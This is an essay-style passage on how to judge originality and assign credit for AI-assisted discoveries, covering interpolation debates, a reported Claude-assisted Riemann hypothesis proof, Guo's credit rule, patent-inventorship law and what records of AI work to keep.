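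Bonnasse-Gahot looked for such a simpler description by training a second network to compress the 128 numbers in an image classifier's last hidden layer into a few and then restore them. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy. In these smaller spaces, most test images did lie inside the hull of the training images. Closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, since a prediction can be an extrapolation in the full space and an interpolation in the simpler one.

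The claim that a network only interpolates is testable once someone specifies the space it interpolates in and where it should fail. For example, on a grid of sums modulo 7, one could guess 5 + 2 by averaging its neighbors, 5 + 1 = 6 and 5 + 3 = 1, but this gives 3.5 instead of 0. A network that worked this way would fail wherever the total wraps around, and Nanda and colleagues' transformer did not fail there. A critic could answer that the transformer interpolates on circles instead, but training had to find those circles, and they are much of what makes the method interesting.

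If critics choose the space in which to judge interpolation only after seeing the results, they can describe almost any success as interpolation. Freeborn describes a network that Gary Marcus trained to copy even numbers. It worked on nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so the failure on odd numbers looks like a failure to interpolate. In binary, every even number ends in 0 and every odd number in 1, so the same failure looks like a failure to extrapolate.

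Mathematical proofs have no agreed space in which to place them, so saying that the unit distance proof lies "between" earlier papers is so far only a metaphor. Gowers's list of hints comes closer to a measure of distance, because it is based on how much experts would need to be told. Even if a proof does lie between earlier ones, it can still be one that nobody had found before.

### Results that nobody could have known in advance

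Turing's point about consequences is stronger if training is computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to its result. Many calculations have shortcuts. For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 takes 99 additions, but the formula 100 × 101 / 2 gives 5,050 directly.

A calculation can behave erratically without being irreducible. The population formula 4*x*(1 − *x*) turns tiny differences into large ones, yet it has a shortcut. If the starting value is written as the squared sine of an angle, each step doubles the angle. For 0.51 the angle is about 45.573 degrees. Ten doublings, after removing full turns, give about 226.7 degrees. The squared sine of that angle is 0.53, which is the tenth value, found without calculating the nine before it.

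If training a particular network is computationally irreducible, the training setup determines the method the network learns, but nobody could have known that method without running the training or doing an equally long calculation. So the designers would not have had the method already when they started the run, even though it followed from what they wrote.

Mathematics supports the same answer without any assumption about irreducibility. Axioms that mathematicians accepted long before 2026 already implied that Erdős's conjecture was false, but nobody credits the people who wrote those axioms with the disproof. Every theorem follows from earlier assumptions, so if that ruled out originality, no theorem could be original.

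Irreducibility cannot prove that a method is original. Turing wrote a small program that answered one sixteen-digit number with another, and defied anyone to predict its replies from those they had seen. Such unpredictable numbers are easy to produce and are not discoveries. It is also an open question whether a large network's exact weights can be predicted without training it, and even if they can't, its method may be predictable. Morwani and colleagues, for example, derived the waves in certain addition networks from the objective and architecture, without needing to train them.

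### Origin and originality

How new a method is and where it came from are separate questions, but learning where it came from can show that it is less new than it seemed. In 2002 researchers reported that a New Caledonian crow named Betty had bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. This looked like a flash of insight. Halina recounts that others later found that these crows make hooked tools in the wild, so Betty may have drawn on an existing habit. Similarly, Barreto and Price's proof of Problem 333 was thought to be the first until somebody found Erdős's 1977 paper.

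In both cases, the explanation revealed an earlier version of the achievement. Tracing the unit distance proof to number theory papers, rewards and random choices would not reveal an earlier version of the proof unless one of those papers already contained it.

Dixon treats a method as unoriginal if its origin can be explained. Using the Lovelace Test as a definition has the same effect. Liu, Nan and colleagues also did this when they counted a component as original only if it had no apparent source. Under that rule, finding more sources can only lower the share of original ideas. People make the same mistake in reverse when they call a method creative because nobody can explain or predict it.

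The interpolation claim makes this mistake when it is based only on the output having come from the training data, but not when it is based on a measurement of how far the output is from that data. The objections about understanding, intention and curiosity do not depend on the mistake, because if they are right, they apply equally to a system that nobody can explain.

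## Deciding who gets credit

A method can be original without any one party deserving all the credit. Someone has to choose the problem, build the system that works on it, supply the key idea, carry it out, check the result and explain it. A mathematician working alone may do almost all of this, so people rarely ask which part the credit is for. With learned systems, several parties often share the work. In the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, Erdős chose the problem, OpenAI built the system, the model found and carried out the idea, and outside mathematicians checked and explained it.

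### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line called the critical line. These zeros, the inputs that make the function equal 0, determine how the prime numbers are spread out. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he found with Claude, the company's AI model.

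The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of Alpöge's account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he was trying to combine two quite different ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, and that he led the work to the right analogue of that setting. From then on, he says, Claude increasingly took the lead, and near the end it "far outpaced" him.

The argument is based on one by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis about counting solutions to equations in modular arithmetic. His method is to find a polynomial that has every solution as a root many times over. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution is a root ten times over, there are at most 100 solutions. The number of repeats is called the multiplicity, and mathematicians usually detect it by taking derivatives. Whole numbers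 have no derivative, so the method doesn't carry over directly to the original hypothesis.

The new proof uses theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, to imitate multiplicity. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, so a count up to a million would use a thousand. Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians and says Claude made tens of suggestions like it. He also says he has little mastery of the branch of mathematics these later steps belong to.

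| Contribution | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Riemann posed it, and Alpöge decided to attempt it |
| Building the system | Anthropic built Claude, and many volunteers built the proof-checking library |
| Supplying the key ideas | Stepanov, Alpöge and Claude, with help from earlier work by OpenAI |
| Carrying them out | Alpöge and Claude, with Claude doing most of the later part |
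| Checking the proof | Volunteers, using several independent programs |
| Explaining it | Nobody yet |

The table includes OpenAI because Alpöge's timeline, which runs from October 6 to November 16, starts with OpenAI's announcement of a result related to Stepanov's method. *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release included a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Terence Tao called the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years.

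The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after its release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, several independently written programs had accepted the proof, and two more had confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis and not some similar statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, used Anthropic's own Claude Code to run such checks. This hardly weakens them, because the results come from the checking programs, which anyone can run again.

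Explaining the proof is a much bigger job. Pagel (2026) points out in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that no human has read all the code, and that a version in ordinary language would run to more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, reading it would take almost 14 years. Alpöge plans to write a proper account once he can simplify the argument, but someone else may write one first and would deserve credit for it.

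Most of what we know about who supplied which idea comes from Alpöge. He has a reason to praise Claude, because he works for the company that sells it, but also to emphasize his own part, because he has dreamed of solving this problem since childhood. Some of the evidence for Claude's contribution comes from Claude itself, which compiled the timeline and wrote a summary that Alpöge says he is partly paraphrasing for the steps where Claude was the expert.

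Other people describe the same division of work differently. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "Alpöge's proof" and congratulate only him. Mowshowitz's headline puts Claude first. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus credits Alpöge in the title of his post, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), and argues that current AI could not have found the proof without Alpöge's guidance. He also credits the hundreds or thousands of people who built Mathlib, the library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that the proof depends on.

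Some evidence supports Marcus's view. In August, an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis with much less expert guidance and failed. But the model may have improved by November, when it also had access to OpenAI's October results. Even if Marcus is right, this wouldn't settle how to divide the credit, because the proof may have needed both Alpöge and Claude.

### Subtracting what a machine could do

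In August 2026 the mathematician Qi Guo, of Renmin University of China, proposed a rule for judging how much people contributed to a paper. The rule, set out in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026), would subtract everything standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. People would get credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organizing a theory or taking responsibility for the result.

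The rule gives authors less reason to hide their use of AI. Guo thinks nobody can reliably detect AI use from a paper's style, so he would apply the same subtraction to every paper. An author who passed off a routine AI calculation as their own work would gain nothing. The rule would also give more weight to new definitions and theories, which Guo thinks can be worth more than solving someone else's problem.

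A paper from the same month is a good test of the rule because a machine produced its key step. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026) raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line from five twelfths, about 42%, to two thirds. The paper lists the model, Claude, as its only author.

The work began when Jarred Sumner, who was running the session, told Claude to resume its attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) shows that he later asked for "more ideas and directions". Claude replied with seven and sent separate copies of itself to investigate four of them. One copy, called E2, was told to study a matrix built from the prime numbers, count its negative eigenvalues (eigenvalues are numbers that summarize what a matrix does), and use the count to limit how many zeros could be off the critical line.

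E2 found that the count was zero in every range it could compute, so the count gave no useful limit. E2 then counted the positive eigenvalues. Suppose a stretch of the zeta function has 100 different zeros. Each zero on the line accounts for at most one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair also accounts for at most one. There can therefore be at most 100 positive eigenvalues, and each pair off the line lowers that maximum by one. The primes imply that there are at least about 75, so at most about 25 pairs are off the line and at least about 50 zeros are on it.

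This already beat the record. Sumner asked whether the share could go higher, and another copy of Claude found a sharper inequality that raised it to two thirds. Two mathematicians at Anthropic, Ralph Furman and Alpöge, then studied the argument and took responsibility for presenting it.

If Claude counts as a standard tool, Guo's rule subtracts almost the entire argument. People are left with credit for the responsibility that Furman and Alpöge took on and for Sumner's choice of problem. But Sumner had asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, not a result about the share of zeros on the line. Daniel Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya had already published a question that Claude's paper answers, and according to the paper, they and two colleagues supplied every analytic ingredient it uses.

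This seems a fair measure of what the people in the session contributed, which is all Guo's rule is meant to provide. The rule doesn't assign credit for the idea of counting positive eigenvalues. Guo calls AI "a tool, not a mathematical person", so on his view no one would get that credit. The paper credits the argument to Claude, yet also describes Sumner as "in every meaningful sense the paper's human co-author". Guo could accept the paper's whole account of who did what and still object to its byline.

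The rule is also hard to apply as written. The version of Claude that found the result was unreleased, so it was hardly a standard tool in August. If a similar model becomes public next year, standard tools will be able to reproduce the same argument. A person who had found it by hand would then lose credit even though the work had not changed. Judging each paper by the tools available when its author did the work would avoid this.

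"Reproduce" needs a definition too, because a model that has read a published proof may be able to repeat it without being able to find it on its own. A small hint can also greatly change what a weaker model can do, as the unit distance problem showed. A fair test would use a model trained before the proof appeared and give it only what the author started with. For the Riemann hypothesis, the test would be whether such a model could have thought of combining Alpöge's two ideas.

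### Public knowledge and prizes

In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that the purpose of mathematics is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. He compares people who propose reserving certain problems for humans to cancer researchers who refuse a quick cure because they value the experience of running experiments. He says anyone who wants to exclude AI should explain how the public would benefit.

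Juhász addresses whether to use AI and leaves open how to share the credit, but he insists on proper attribution and on respect for ideas shared in confidence. He notes that a mathematician may forget a conversation and later "independently" rediscover an idea from it, and compares this to a language model that has the conversation in its training data.

His view does give a reason to reward explanation more than mathematicians usually do. He says that a readable proof gives others new techniques to study and generalize. So far, the public has learned from the proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but few if any people can learn the proof's techniques from 17 million lines of code. If credit is meant to encourage work that adds to public understanding, whoever makes the proof readable should get a good deal of it.

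The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the hypothesis, also values understanding. In its December 4 statement, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute called the proof a moment of enormous historic significance but said the path to "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. It said the principles behind its prize rules remain valid.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) normally requires a solution to be published in a respected refereed outlet, undergo at least two years of scrutiny, and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. Posting code on a personal website doesn't start the two-year period. The institute can give the prize to one person or divide it. It pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier, and it can include those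 people in the award.

That rule could make OpenAI's October work relevant, although the rules describe awards to people, and it may be unclear which person at OpenAI had the insight. If the institute cannot decide who deserves credit for a solution, it may award no prize.

### Who conceived the invention?

Patent offices and courts have had to give firmer answers about who gets credit, because every patent application must name an inventor. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied in several countries for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light. He named his AI system DABUS as the inventor and said it had devised both without him.

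In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled that an inventor must be a human being, because the Patent Act refers to inventors as individuals. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. In December 2023 the UK Supreme Court also ruled against him. British law defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, and the court held that this must be a person. It also rejected his argument that owning DABUS gave him a right to patents on what it produced. Under the designer argument, Thaler's work in building the system would be the source of the originality, but it earned him no patent.

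Because Thaler denied devising the inventions, neither court had to decide what happens when a person invents something with AI's help. The British judges said the outcome might well have been different if he had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

American patent law credits an invention to whoever conceived it, meaning whoever formed a definite idea of the complete, working thing. People who only build or test the invention can't claim a share of it. For example, scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of using the drug AZT against HIV, and government scientists tested it on infected cells and found that it worked. In 1994 the Federal Circuit held that, for five of the six patents in dispute, the tests didn't make the government scientists joint inventors, because the company's idea was already complete.

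It also assumes that the complete idea formed in somebody's mind. If a model proposes a drug and people test it, those people have the same role as the government scientists, but nobody has the role of the company's scientists. The person who asked the model for a drug doesn't qualify either, because they stated a desired result without conceiving a way to achieve it. Guo's rule would give that person some credit for choosing the problem.

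In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office issued guidance allowing people to patent an invention made with AI if at least one person had contributed significantly to each claim (a numbered statement of what the patent covers). The office adapted this test from a court case about human joint inventors. In November 2025 it replaced the guidance. The new version treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and requires a person to have conceived the invention. The earlier test now applies only when deciding whether people are joint inventors with each other.

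It isn't clear whether this standard makes patents easier or harder to get. A strict reading would require a person working alone with AI to have conceived the complete invention, not just contributed significantly to it. But if examiners treat whatever a tool supplies as its user's own idea, a person could get a patent after doing very little. The comparison with laboratory equipment gives little help in the hardest cases, because such equipment doesn't usually propose complete inventions.

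By November 2026, no court had ruled on the approach in the US patent office's guidance, which does not bind judges, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on a warning from the law firm Nixon Peabody. Legal experts expect defendants in patent cases to argue that no human conceived the invention. Based on the ruling in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, the firm warns that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate an entire patent, including claims that people did conceive.

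PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026) reports that companies are using AI agents to produce inventions faster than patent offices can define who owns them. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that buyers and investors should price uncertainty about who invented something as a separate risk.

If no human conceived an invention, no one can legally be named as its inventor, and a patent on it is invalid. The owner can keep the invention secret, or have people develop it further and patent what they add. Otherwise, competitors who learn of it may be free to use it. An applicant therefore has a strong financial reason to overstate the human contribution, and often nobody outside the company can check the claim.

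### What to keep a record of

Prompts are the most direct evidence of what people contributed. 商傳媒 gives two examples. Someone who supplies genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and asks for genes that meet specific conditions can argue that the AI only carried out instructions, but someone who asks for every possible therapy in a body of cancer data would have to point to creative selection or testing afterward. Opponents in a lawsuit may be able to demand saved prompts, and using a public AI tool can compromise trade secrets.

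Anthropic's transcript of E2's work contains the instructions, the documents E2 wrote, the time of each of its 54 messages, and summaries of most of its commands. A reader can use it to confirm that Claude rather than Sumner wrote the instructions, and that the instructions did not suggest counting positive eigenvalues. A calculation based on positive eigenvalues appears at 22:31 and the full argument at 23:48, so the idea seems to have developed over more than an hour.

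The transcript doesn't show how E2 made the crucial change. The argument appears after about 37 minutes with almost no visible output, and the session file did not preserve the model's private reasoning. The transcript also doesn't identify the model version. Guo recommends that papers disclose what AI tools did, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof, and keep exact technical details in a separate record when necessary. The version matters under his own rule, because what counts as reproducible depends on which model one tries.

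The record should include failed attempts because a list of only successes can make a lucky search look like insight. Anthropic published the approaches from the August search that failed or led nowhere. Three of them, E1, E3 and E5, started within minutes of E2. This suggests that Claude did not know in advance which approach would work, and that some of the credit belongs to whatever separated good results from bad ones.

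A record should therefore also describe the evaluators, the tests and reviewers used to decide what to keep. In the August search, Claude told its copies to try their ideas on functions for which the equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis is false. A method that "proved" the hypothesis for one of those had to be wrong. Three more copies then looked for specific errors in E2's argument without seeing one another's reviews. A person who had designed these tests would deserve part of the credit for the result, much as the people who write AlphaEvolve's evaluators do.

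Complete records would show who suggested what, but not what would have happened without those suggestions. To learn whether the Riemann proof needed Alpöge's suggestion, someone would have to run the same version of Claude without it many times, since any one run might fail by bad luck. This is possible only if Anthropic keeps that version and is willing to pay for the runs.
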